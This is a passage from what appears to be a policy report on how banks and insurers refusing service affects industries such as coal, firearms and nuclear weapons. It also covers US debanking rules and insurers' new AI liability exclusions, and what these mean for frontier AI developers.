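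Other banks turned away new customers but kept old ones. Allman, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Financed Emissions and Banks' Lending Portfolios*, studied large shared loans by 233 banks in 40 countries. After the Paris agreement, banks that had lent heavily to energy companies cut the emissions financed through their loans to new energy customers by about 20 percent, mainly by taking on fewer new customers. They made no such cut for companies they had lent to in the previous five years. In the coal study, by contrast, most of the lost borrowing had come from companies' established banks. Banks may be more willing to drop a coal miner than an oil company or an electric utility.

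In Brazil, banks exempt from a new environmental rule took up much of the lending that larger banks gave up. In 2017 the country began requiring its largest banks, those with assets above 10 percent of GDP, to account for environmental risks when calculating how much capital they needed. These banks moved lending away from the affected sectors and shortened their remaining loans. According to the World Bank's *All About Finance* blog, exempt banks lent more to the same sectors and for longer. *Climate Change Regulations*, by Miguel Liriano, Pedraza Morales and Ruiz Ortega, found that the large banks' withdrawal had no substantial effect on the wider economy.

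Akgündüz, Cilasun and colleagues (2026) found in *Climate Risk and Credit Allocation* that private and foreign banks in Turkey reduced lending to high-carbon industries after the Paris agreement, while state banks, which hold 46 percent of the banking sector's assets, continued to support them. A state bank answers to a government that may want the industry to survive, so public pressure is unlikely to change its lending.

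Banks can also abandon their commitments. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had 145 members in late 2024 but had ceased operations by December 2025 (Lumsdon-Taylor, 2025, *Banks should be investing in climate change*). JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, HSBC and Barclays had already left. A company that can get by for a few years may therefore find some of its old lenders willing to lend again.

### Why the results differ

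| | Coal companies (Green and Vallee) | Choke Point trades (Sachdeva and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that withdrew | Had provided about 60% of the industry's debt | 11 of the 30 largest US banks |
| Typical size | About $500 million per loan or bond issue (listed US companies) | About $6 million per company from each bank |
| Typical length | Plants run for decades | Loans average just under four years |
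| Effect on total borrowing | About 15 to 20% lower for more exposed companies | No measurable change |

In the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed*, Billy Xu, one of the Choke Point researchers, attributed the result to the operation singling out only some banks, which let others step in. This is probably part of the answer, but the 11 banks made up a substantial part of the market. They included JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, and they appear from the study's summary figures to have accounted for about two-thirds of the cases in which a company began borrowing from a new bank.

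The banks also differed in how far they withdrew. A targeted bank that kept a small company as a customer typically cut its credit by about a tenth, whereas the nine banks that left CONSOL had been providing 70 percent of its credit line. The untargeted banks in 2013 had little reason to turn business away because no one was pressuring them. By contrast, campaigners pressure every large bank over coal, so even a bank without a coal policy risks criticism if it takes on customers that others drop.

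Coal companies' larger loans were harder to replace, because many mid-sized banks can make a $6 million loan but few can take over a large bank's share of a $500 million one. Yet within each study, the smaller companies suffered more. Large companies can sell bonds, and banks compete for their other business. A large loan is therefore a weakness mainly for a company that is small or little known.

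The length of a project matters because lenders look ahead. A bank that finances a power plant must consider whether anyone will refinance it in ten years, so policies set to tighten in 2030 can discourage a loan today. An owner may also close an old plant early because it expects future refusals. A gun shop with a four-year loan has much less reason to worry about what banks will do in a decade.

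Coal's own decline may also have mattered. World production was much higher in 2020 than in 2000, but US output had fallen steeply. *Determinants of coal exit strategy in the banking industry* (Jamet, Bousquet and Masse, 2023) found that banks' coal policies tended to follow their home countries' energy policies, so banks were often leaving an industry that their governments had begun to give up. Green and Vallee's comparisons within countries remove much of this effect, and in the study of mine insurance the effect on closures was, if anything, stronger where coal prices were high. Neither result shows what would happen to an industry that lenders expect to grow. Banks without an exit policy would have more reason to compete for its business, as the untargeted banks did during Operation Choke Point.

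## Cases of refused service and the political response

When banks and insurers refuse a customer that politicians want to keep in business, the politicians may retaliate. In Australia, refusals to serve a single coal mine led to a parliamentary inquiry. The US government has gone further, and since August 2025 its policy has been to stop banks from turning away lawful businesses for political reasons.

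### The Carmichael coal mine

Adani, an Indian conglomerate, bought the Carmichael coal deposit in Queensland in 2010 and planned one of the largest coal mines in the world. Opponents fought the mine in the courts and in public. According to Environmental Law Australia's *Carmichael Coal Mine Case*, their campaign became Australia's biggest environmental campaign since the 1980s.

Campaigners against Adani's Carmichael coal mine went to the banks first. By June 2019 almost 40 major banks had refused to lend, according to the campaign group Market Forces in *Adani still vulnerable on insurance for its Carmichael mine and railway* (2019), and Adani had promised to pay for the mine with its own money. Some observers doubted the promise and suspected Adani was only putting off a billion-dollar writedown. But in late 2018 the company had also announced a smaller plan, which cut the cost from about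 A$16.5 billion to about A$2 billion. The mine would start at 10 to 15 million tonnes of coal a year, compared with up to 60 million under the original plan, and would use existing railway for much of the route to the coast.

Insurance was the campaigners' second target. Market Forces' *The Adani List* notes that Adani usually has to renew its insurance for the mine, the railway and the port every year, so a refusal could stop a mine that was already financed. Fourteen insurers had publicly ruled out the project by June 2019, and the number later grew to more than 40.

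Some insurers had been covering the work anyway, including AXA, despite its coal policy. In June 2020 the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported that Liberty International Underwriters, HDI Global, the Australian arm of AXA XL and the reinsurer Aspen Re had charged Adani for policies at Carmichael. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that insurers with links to the mine then began to distance themselves from it.

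Adani stayed insured despite the refusals. In 2021, after the British insurer RSA and the reinsurer Conduit Re had also refused, a spokesperson said the company had the insurance it required, as Wood reported in *Adani insists insurance is in place and coal weeks away from exporting*. The first coal was ready for export at the end of that year. *A Balancing Act* (2026), by the law firm Wotton Kearney, lists the usual ways for an Australian coal company to replace a lost insurer, any of which Adani could have used: bearing more of each loss itself, spreading the rest over more insurers, or buying cover abroad.

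Adani's contractors may have had more trouble than Adani did. The builder BMD, whose insurers would no longer cover coal-related work, doubted that it or any other company could build the rail link to the mine, according to Green Career's *Bravus blacklist outlined*. The Insurer's *Adani mine contractor faces insurance crisis as carriers refuse to provide cover* reported that a major contractor might ask the Australian government to insure it. BMD had complained to a parliamentary inquiry into how regulators oversee investment in export industries, which Keith Pitt, the resources minister, had set up after lobbying by a member of parliament from Queensland.

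The mine opened more than ten years after Adani bought the deposit, at a fraction of the planned size and with Adani's own money. The refusals explain only part of this, since court cases and years of low coal prices also held the project back. Adani may also have paid more for insurance, but its contracts are private. An owner with less money would probably have had to give up when the banks refused.

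### Makers of nuclear weapons

The Don't Bank on the Bomb campaign asks banks, pension funds and insurers to stop financing the companies that build nuclear weapons. The Dutch peace organisation PAX runs it with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The campaign publishes lists of institutions that finance these companies and institutions that exclude them. Its report on exclusions profiled 109 banks, pension funds, asset managers and insurers with published group-wide exclusion policies, according to a summary by the sustainable finance library Altiorem, *Moving away from mass destruction*. The Dutch pension fund ABP, one of the largest in Europe, announced in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons makers.

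ABP's decision came a few months after 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. The treaty, which took effect in 2021, forbids its members to develop, make, possess or use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it does not bind the governments that order the weapons. But a financier that wants to stop funding nuclear weapons makers can cite a UN treaty instead of defending its own moral judgment.

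The campaign's 2024 report counted 260 institutions with significant investments in the industry or loans to it, a quarter fewer than when the treaty took effect (Muñoz, ICAN, *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*). The 2026 edition counted 301 (PAX, *Don't Bank on the Bomb 2026*, 2026). They held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds and had provided just under $300 billion in loans and underwriting (Don't Bank on the Bomb, *Investing in the Arms Race*). The value of the shares and bonds had risen by more than $195 billion since the previous analysis, though some of that increase must come from higher share prices rather than new money. Beyond Nuclear's *New Don't Bank on the Bomb* blames the growth on record military spending and a coordinated push by arms makers and officials, including former NATO leaders, to bring more private investors into weapons companies.

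Nuclear weapons makers do not seem to be giving up the work because financiers have left. The campaign profiled 24 main producers in 2024 and 25 in 2026. Don't Bank on the Bomb explains that BWXT, one of the companies it added, was left off the earlier list because its financial data were not available in time, so the higher count does not mean that the industry grew.

The reason is probably that the customers are governments. BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin, RTX and others hold government nuclear weapons contracts worth billions of dollars, and a government that wants the weapons can pay more, advance the money or take over the factory. These companies are also large and have plenty of other business.

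### The National Rifle Association

Private groups put pressure on financiers at Carmichael and in the weapons campaign, but in New York a regulator did. The National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun-rights group, endorsed insurance policies for its members, including one called Carry Guard that could pay the legal costs of a member who shot someone. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates both insurers and banks, concluded that Carry Guard broke state law, partly because it covered intentional crimes. In 2018 the broker Lockton and the insurers Chubb and Lloyd's, which provided the NRA's policies, agreed to pay fines totaling more than $13 million and to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance in the state, even lawful policies.

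The NRA sued, alleging that the department's head, Maria Vullo, had targeted it because of its politics. By its account, she met Lloyd's executives after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and offered to be lenient about other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official may not use power over insurers to make them punish a customer for its views. Officials may still criticise a group, urge companies not to deal with it, and prosecute real breaches of insurance law. The Court distinguished persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's authority over the company, the wording and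 tone of the message, whether it mentioned bad consequences, and whether the company took it as a threat.

The NRA has gained little from its 2024 Supreme Court victory. The *Brief in Opposition* by Vullo's lawyers, Katyal, Havemann and Alekseyeva (2025), stressed that the justices had left open whether she was immune from being sued for damages. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York decided that she was, citing a "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against the NRA's business partners and infringing the NRA's own rights (quoted in Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). Gun Owners Foundation's *NRA v. Vullo* describes the 2024 decision as a ruling that New York's pressure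 was unconstitutional, but no court has tried the facts.

The principle applies well beyond guns. Courts have since cited the decision in cases about speakers of many political views, according to a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now*. But the principle protects a customer's speech, and most refusals concern what the customer makes. It also applies only to officials, so an insurer that drops an unpopular customer on its own initiative does not violate the First Amendment.

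### The net-zero alliances

A refusal by one insurer or bank often fails because a competitor takes the customer. Competitors could prevent this by agreeing to refuse together, but they would risk breaking antitrust law. American law generally lets a company choose its own customers but is hostile to agreements among competitors about whom to refuse. A joint refusal would work by leaving the customer with nowhere else to go, which also makes it look like an illegal boycott.

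The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 partly exempts US insurers from federal antitrust law by leaving much of the insurance business to state regulators, so insurers can share data on losses and develop standard policy wording together. The exemption does not cover boycotts, a term the Supreme Court read fairly narrowly in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Insurers that jointly insist on certain terms for a policy are not necessarily boycotting anyone, but they are if they also refuse the customer unrelated business to gain leverage. By that reasoning, insurers would have more freedom to agree on an exclusion than to agree to refuse a company all coverage until it changed its conduct. They would still have to comply with state antitrust law and the law of other countries.

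The net-zero alliances were a much milder kind of cooperation. Banks, insurers and asset managers formed separate groups with support from the United Nations, and members promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending, underwriting or investments to net zero by 2050. Members set their own targets, and membership did not oblige them to refuse any particular customer.

The insurers' group, the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, collapsed first. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk, and Zurich followed within days. In May more than twenty Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members questioning whether the alliance was legal. Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re and others left that month. The United Nations Environment Programme closed the alliance in 2024 and replaced it with a discussion forum that sets no targets.

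The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted longer. Members began to leave in late 2024 because they feared antitrust lawsuits, and more left after President Trump took office in January 2025, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025). The departures spread from American banks to Canadian ones and then to banks elsewhere (ESG Dive, 2025). The alliance loosened its climate target that spring. In August it asked members to vote on whether it should give up membership and become a source of guidance, and it paused its work in the meantime, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted it. Members approved the change, and the alliance shut down in October, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025).

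The asset managers' group continued in a weaker form. It suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

No court found that any of the three alliances had broken the law. The threat of an antitrust case was enough, because a bank got little from membership and a case could tie it up in litigation for years. Texas and other states did sue BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

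Many members left the alliances without giving up their own policies. In 2025 Wells Fargo dropped its climate goals, but the other five major US banks still had theirs when the Sierra Club wrote *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Allianz and Zurich kept coal policies that were among the strictest after leaving the insurers' alliance. The antitrust threat ended cooperation among members, which matters most when a customer can replace one insurer but not all of them.

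### Whether stigma brings restrictive laws

Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury gave the best-known argument that stigma can hurt a company even when its money is replaceable. Disapproval can frighten off suppliers, contractors, customers and possible employees, and weaken the company in negotiations and in bids for public contracts or licenses. Above all, legislators may pass restrictive laws, and the prospect of such laws alone makes future profits less certain and the shares less valuable. They thought campaigns grow in waves, beginning with a few committed institutions, spreading to universities and cities, and finally reaching the big international investors. By 2013 the fossil fuel campaign had won the support of 41 institutions, according to Mongabay's *Divestment campaign could cause considerable damage to fossil fuel industry* (2013).

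The Carmichael case supports the part about suppliers, since insurers refused to cover BMD because of its client. It counts against the prediction about laws, because Queensland gave the mine its last major environmental approvals in 2019, when the campaign was near its height, and the federal parliament investigated the banks and insurers instead of the mine.

Nuclear weapons are a more mixed case. Campaigners won an international ban, about the most restrictive law possible, but only from governments that do not have the weapons. Companies in nuclear-armed states kept their contracts, and financiers returned once their own governments wanted to rearm. In New York, officials sided with the campaigners, and this led to a Supreme Court ruling that limits what officials can do.

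Fossil fuel companies in the United States have gained protective laws, as state legislators responded to bank and insurer policies on coal, oil and gas by trying to penalise the banks and insurers. Ansar and colleagues reviewed campaigns against targets such as tobacco and apartheid, which few powerful governments were prepared to defend for long. Stigma probably leads to restrictive laws when legislators are undecided about the industry, and to laws against the financiers when legislators see the industry as a source of jobs or national strength. The tobacco campaign took decades, so stigma may also need more time to restrict coal, but that is less useful to anyone who wants to restrain a fast-growing industry within a few years.

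Frontier developers have powerful supporters in governments that want AI for economic and military reasons, so in that respect they resemble weapons makers more than tobacco companies. A serious accident could quickly reduce that support.

### American rules on turning customers away

Politicians call it debanking when a bank closes an account or refuses a service for reasons other than financial risk. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14331* (2025), which covers refusals by a bank, credit union "or other financial services provider" based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business activities that the provider "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons." The order directed regulators to look for banks with such policies, past or present, and to punish those that had broken existing law.

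The law firm Covington found in *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) that no act of Congress specifically outlaws all the conduct the executive order describes. The order cites statutes against unfair or deceptive practices and against discrimination in lending, but none of them specifically forbids a bank to close an account on political or reputational grounds. Covington expected regulators to need creative readings of the law, which courts might reject. The order does not apply to decisions based on genuine credit risk or the risk of money laundering.

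Bank regulators have changed their own conduct more than the duties of banks. For about thirty years, examiners treated reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank, as something banks should manage. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) ended that practice with a joint rule, which the FDIC (2026) published in April and which took effect on June 9, 2026. Examiners may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk, or press it to drop a customer solely because the customer's lawful business is politically unpopular. The Federal Reserve stopped considering reputation risk in its examinations in June 2025 and proposed a similar rule in February 2026 (*Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks*, 2026).

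The agencies justified their rule partly with the OCC's finding that its reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once it accounted for the standard ratings of capital, asset quality, liquidity and so on. A bad reputation can still harm a bank, which can lose customers over coal without coming close to failure.

One commenter on the draft rule feared an "economic heckler's veto," in which a powerful customer or investor gets a business cut off by claiming that serving it would damage the bank's reputation. Campaigns against coal lending work more or less this way. But the final rule binds only the agencies. Banks can still consider their reputation when they choose customers, as long as regulators have not improperly pressured them to do so, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

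Political pressure on banks is nevertheless growing. On October 14, 2026, the OCC published its review of the nine largest national banks, among them JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank and Wells Fargo. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), all nine had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit service because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. They had restricted coal, oil and gas exploration, firearms, tobacco, detention facilities and digital assets. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said the banks' decisions on coal came from worries about headlines and protests and had nothing to do with financial risk. He said, "We are not forcing these banks to serve every customer," but doubted that the banks' own reforms would be enough. The OCC is considering further changes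 to its rules for large banks.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then began to act against the same banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questioned whether the bureau has the authority, especially since it has promised to avoid novel legal theories.

Some states have imposed duties directly on banks. Florida forbids banks to refuse a customer on any ground that is not a "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based standard," including grounds related to the customer's line of business. Tennessee's law, in force since July 2024, covers insurers and banks with more than $100 billion in assets, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses State Requirements of Fair Access to Financial Services* (2024). At least eight other states were considering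 similar bills at the time. More have followed, and the industry wants a federal law to override them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026).

Texas took a different approach in 2021, when it ordered state and local agencies to divest from financial firms that used environmental, social or governance factors in their investment decisions. Clark (2026) reported that a federal judge struck the law down in early 2026 for violating free speech, and that the ruling might encourage challenges in other states. Fair-access laws may be safer from such challenges because they regulate whom a bank serves rather than the positions it takes on climate change.

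### Whether these rules would protect an AI developer

Training and selling AI models is a lawful business, so a frontier developer that lost its bank could argue that the executive order covers it. It would also have to show that the bank disfavored its work "for political reasons," a phrase the order does not define. The order does not condemn a bank that refuses a loan out of concern that the developer may never earn enough to repay it. If the bank refuses because it fears protests outside its branches, Gould's comments on coal suggest that the OCC would object.

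The hardest case is a bank whose directors believe that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe. Refusing service because a catastrophe would bankrupt the borrower is a credit judgment, but the developer could call the refusal political if the directors want no part in the work however well it pays. The directors may well have both reasons, and the bank would then have good reason to record only the credit risk. A regulator would have to find the real motive in internal documents. The OCC appears willing to do this, since it collected about 420,000 pages from the nine banks.

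Even a developer with a strong case could not sue under the order, which expressly creates no enforceable rights. It could complain to the OCC or rely on any applicable state law. Florida's wording would help it most. Lenders have few past defaults by AI developers to study, so a bank that refused a developer because of general uncertainty might struggle to show that it had applied a quantitative standard.

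The order largely does not reach insurers, though Tennessee's law does. The order's phrase "other financial services provider" might include them, but it relies on bank regulators and the Small Business Administration for enforcement, while the states regulate insurance. Bank regulators also have little authority over private credit funds and bond investors.

A developer would have better protection if the pressure came from officials. The OCC and the FDIC may no longer tell banks to drop a lawful business because it is unpopular. A state insurance commissioner who threatened insurers to punish a developer for its lobbying or public statements would violate the principle in *NRA v. Vullo*. The commissioner could still require insurers to hold more money against AI losses, because that concerns their ability to pay claims.

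The main effect of all this on a large American bank is to make it more cautious about what it publishes. If it adopted a formal exit policy on frontier AI, like the ones banks adopted on coal, the OCC could now cite the policy and politicians could attack it. The bank could still turn developers down one at a time and give financial reasons. Those developers would not get the bank's money, but other lenders would not know that the bank objected to the business itself, so the refusal would carry very little stigma.

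## What AI exclusions say and whom they affect

Insurers have mostly kept their customers and excluded AI losses from their policies, whereas insurers that left coal stopped serving coal companies. Insurers exclude AI losses with an endorsement, a page that changes the terms of a standard policy, and they usually add it at the annual renewal.

Insurers wrote most standard policies without AI in mind, so an ordinary policy often covers an AI loss because no clause rules it out. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?* For example, an employer whose hiring software discriminates may have cover under employment practices insurance, and directors who exaggerate their company's AI may have it under directors' and officers' insurance. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* gives both examples. About twenty years ago insurers found that they were also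 covering hacking unintentionally, so they excluded it from standard policies and began selling cyber insurance separately.

### Berkley's absolute exclusion

In 2025, the American insurer W.R. Berkley introduced one of the broadest AI exclusions and called it "absolute". Berkley wrote it for directors' and officers', professional liability and fiduciary liability insurance, the last of which protects the people who run a company's benefit plans.

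Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition closely follows the EU AI Act's but omits the references to autonomy and to systems that adapt after release. European lawmakers could use a wide definition because they put heavy duties on only some of the systems it includes, whereas Berkley removes insurance cover for all of them. Read literally, Berkley's definition includes spam filters and credit scores. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, an article on Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for companies that buy insurance, points out that many businesses were using such tools long before chatbots.

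Under the clause, Berkley will not pay for any claim arising out of the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". Because the clause includes "alleged" use, an accusation may be enough to exclude a claim, even if the company used no AI. "Any person or entity" extends the exclusion to AI that belongs to a supplier or a criminal. The clause also lists specific cases, including failure to spot content that someone else made with AI, so an accountant who sends a client's money to a fraudster after a deepfaked phone call could lose cover. Other listed cases are poor staff training on AI, products that incorporate AI, and promises that a chatbot makes to customers.

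The rest of Berkley's clause excludes claims over a company's statements about its AI plans or about the threat AI poses to its business. Suppose the directors of a translation agency assure investors that AI will not hurt sales, and the investors sue when it does. The directors would have no cover, even if the agency had never used AI.

Harrington (2026), in *AI Exclusions*, suggests reading the clause with "computers" in place of "artificial intelligence". Nobody would buy that policy, because it would cover almost nothing. Harrington expects absolute exclusions mainly to let insurers sell limited AI cover back to customers. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed the exclusion wording to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association in London, along with questions an insurer could ask a customer, such as who checks the AI's output and what their qualifications are.

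The word "development" matters most to a frontier developer because it describes the company's whole business. A developer that accepted this clause in its professional liability policy would be paying for very little cover. It could argue in court that an exclusion cannot cancel out the cover the customer bought. According to Policyholder Pulse, this argument is strongest for companies built around AI.

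### The three standard forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American insurers use. In January 2026 it made three optional AI exclusions available for general liability insurance (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes if the claim arises out of generative AI |
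|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel, slander and some kinds of copying in advertisements. An insurer that attaches CG 40 48 stops covering claims that an AI-written advertisement defamed a competitor, but still covers claims for bodily injury to a customer.

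ISO's definition is narrower than Berkley's, covering trained systems "with the ability to create content or responses" (quoted in Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*). A program that only scores loan applications would fall under Berkley's definition but probably not under ISO's. However, the exclusion can apply even when the AI is only loosely linked to the injury. In Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse the claim.

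Courts have not yet settled how broadly to read "arising out of" in these forms. American courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. They have sometimes found coverage where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct.

Some insurers wrote their own versions. Hamilton excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, and names ChatGPT and Midjourney among its examples. In *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh quote a professional liability exclusion that applies even when the AI belongs to an outside party, so a company might lose cover because its supplier's software failed. They note that it would also apply where a person made the final decision with some help from AI.

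### What the largest insurers filed

By April 2026, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG had each filed to use ISO's forms or their own equivalents (Rosanes 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Berkshire, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI-related damages from general liability, the policy that almost every business carries. Chubb covers some AI losses but excludes incidents that cause "widespread" losses at the same time. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" likely to produce more claims over time. AIG wanted the option to exclude it but said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion.

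Insurers file new policy wording with state regulators. In April 2026 The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, put approvals at just over 41 percent and refusals below 1 percent in the first months of 2026, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. Both figures can be right if regulators had not yet decided most of the filings in the second count. On either count, regulators have rarely refused an exclusion. When they did, they usually objected that it was too broad, failed to define generative AI, or released the insurer from its duty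 to defend the customer in court.

### How many policies carry an exclusion

A regulator's approval only allows an insurer to use a clause, and nobody appears to have counted the policies that carry one. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

The best available figure counts filings. Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. Rosanes's headline describes these as thousands of policies, but the number of records doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion. An insurer that files one clause in forty states may create forty records, then attach the clause to a hundred thousand policies or to none.

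Seven insurers made more than 60 percent of the filings that Insuraviews examined, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 percent. About 40 percent of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company's main policy has reached its limit. A business could therefore lose its cover for large AI losses while keeping it for small ones.

Market reports suggest that insurers began slowly. In April, a Gallagher broker told Business Insurance that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO forms (*Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, 2026). By July, an Australian trade report, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, said insurers had moved from "discussing to implementing". In November, Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells AI risk evidence to insurers, still warned in an interview with Hinton that insurers that file an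 exclusion do not necessarily use it (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, 2026).

Annual renewals also slow the spread of exclusions. An insurer that won approval in July 2026 could not have the clause in all of its one-year policies until July 2027, even if it added the clause at every renewal.

Most policies probably still had no AI wording in December 2026. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers had not addressed AI in their policies by September. A July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that neither expressly cover nor exclude AI. AIUC sells specialist AI insurance, and *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business)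 reports that some in the industry think its warnings are overstated.

### A company sued over its chatbot

Suppose an online shop sells dishwashers and uses a chatbot, built on a frontier developer's model, to answer questions about installing them. The chatbot gives a customer the wrong instructions, and a leak ruins the kitchen and the apartment below. The customer wins $400,000 in court, and the defense costs another $150,000. The shop has a general liability policy with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible, the part of a loss the shop pays itself.

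Without an AI exclusion, this is an ordinary property damage claim. The insurer runs the defense and pays the damages, and the shop pays $25,000.

If the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer can refuse to pay for the damages or the defense because the damage arose out of generative AI, which leaves the shop to pay $550,000. If the policy includes CG 40 48 instead, the insurer still pays, since a flooded kitchen is not an advertising injury. If the chatbot had falsely accused a rival shop of fraud, the insurer could have refused under either form.

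Real lawsuits often include more than one claim. If the customer also alleges that the dishwasher's hose was defective, the insurer would probably have to pay the $150,000 for lawyers even with CG 40 47 in place, because American insurers must generally defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. It could still dispute the damages. A customer who wants to be sure of getting paid therefore has a reason to include the hose claim.

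Coverage can also depend on when the damage happened. Many general liability policies are "occurrence-based", meaning the policy in force at that time pays. If the kitchen flooded in 2025, the shop could claim on its 2025 policy, which probably had no AI exclusion.

The shop might then try to recover the money from the company that made the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. If the shop paid $30,000 in that period, it could recover at most that much and would still lose at least $520,000. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect business customers against some intellectual property claims, but that would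 not help with a flood.

Berkley's exclusion would matter for mistakes that cause only financial loss. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount for a bereaved passenger, the airline had to honor it, at a cost of 812 Canadian dollars. A general liability policy would not normally pay for this, because the broken promise injured nobody and damaged no property. A professional liability policy might, unless it contained a clause like Berkley's, which expressly lists chatbots' promises.

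### Why insurers exclude AI

Insurers have too little claims history to set a price. Known losses range from Air Canada's 812 dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so an average would mean little. The solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $110 million from Google over an AI search summary that falsely described a lawsuit against the company. More data is arriving, but businesses that merely use AI barely appear in a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, according to Sellers (2026) in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

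Insurers' questions about computer security don't help much either, because an AI system can fail without being hacked, as when a chatbot invents a legal citation. Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard security measure, such as patching software or checking users' identities, would have helped in 329 of them.

Insurers also fear that many customers could suffer losses at once because they use the same model. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $100,000 AI loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and the total will usually be within $2 million of that. If all the customers instead use one model, which has a 1 percent chance a year of failing and harming them all, the average annual cost is still $10 million. But the insurer would pay nothing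 in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, a loss that premiums of $10 million a year would not prepare it for.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that produces 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Chubb's exclusion for "widespread" incidents specifically addresses this problem. Berkley's and ISO's exclusions are much broader, since they also remove coverage for isolated accidents, whose cost insurers could spread across many customers in the usual way.

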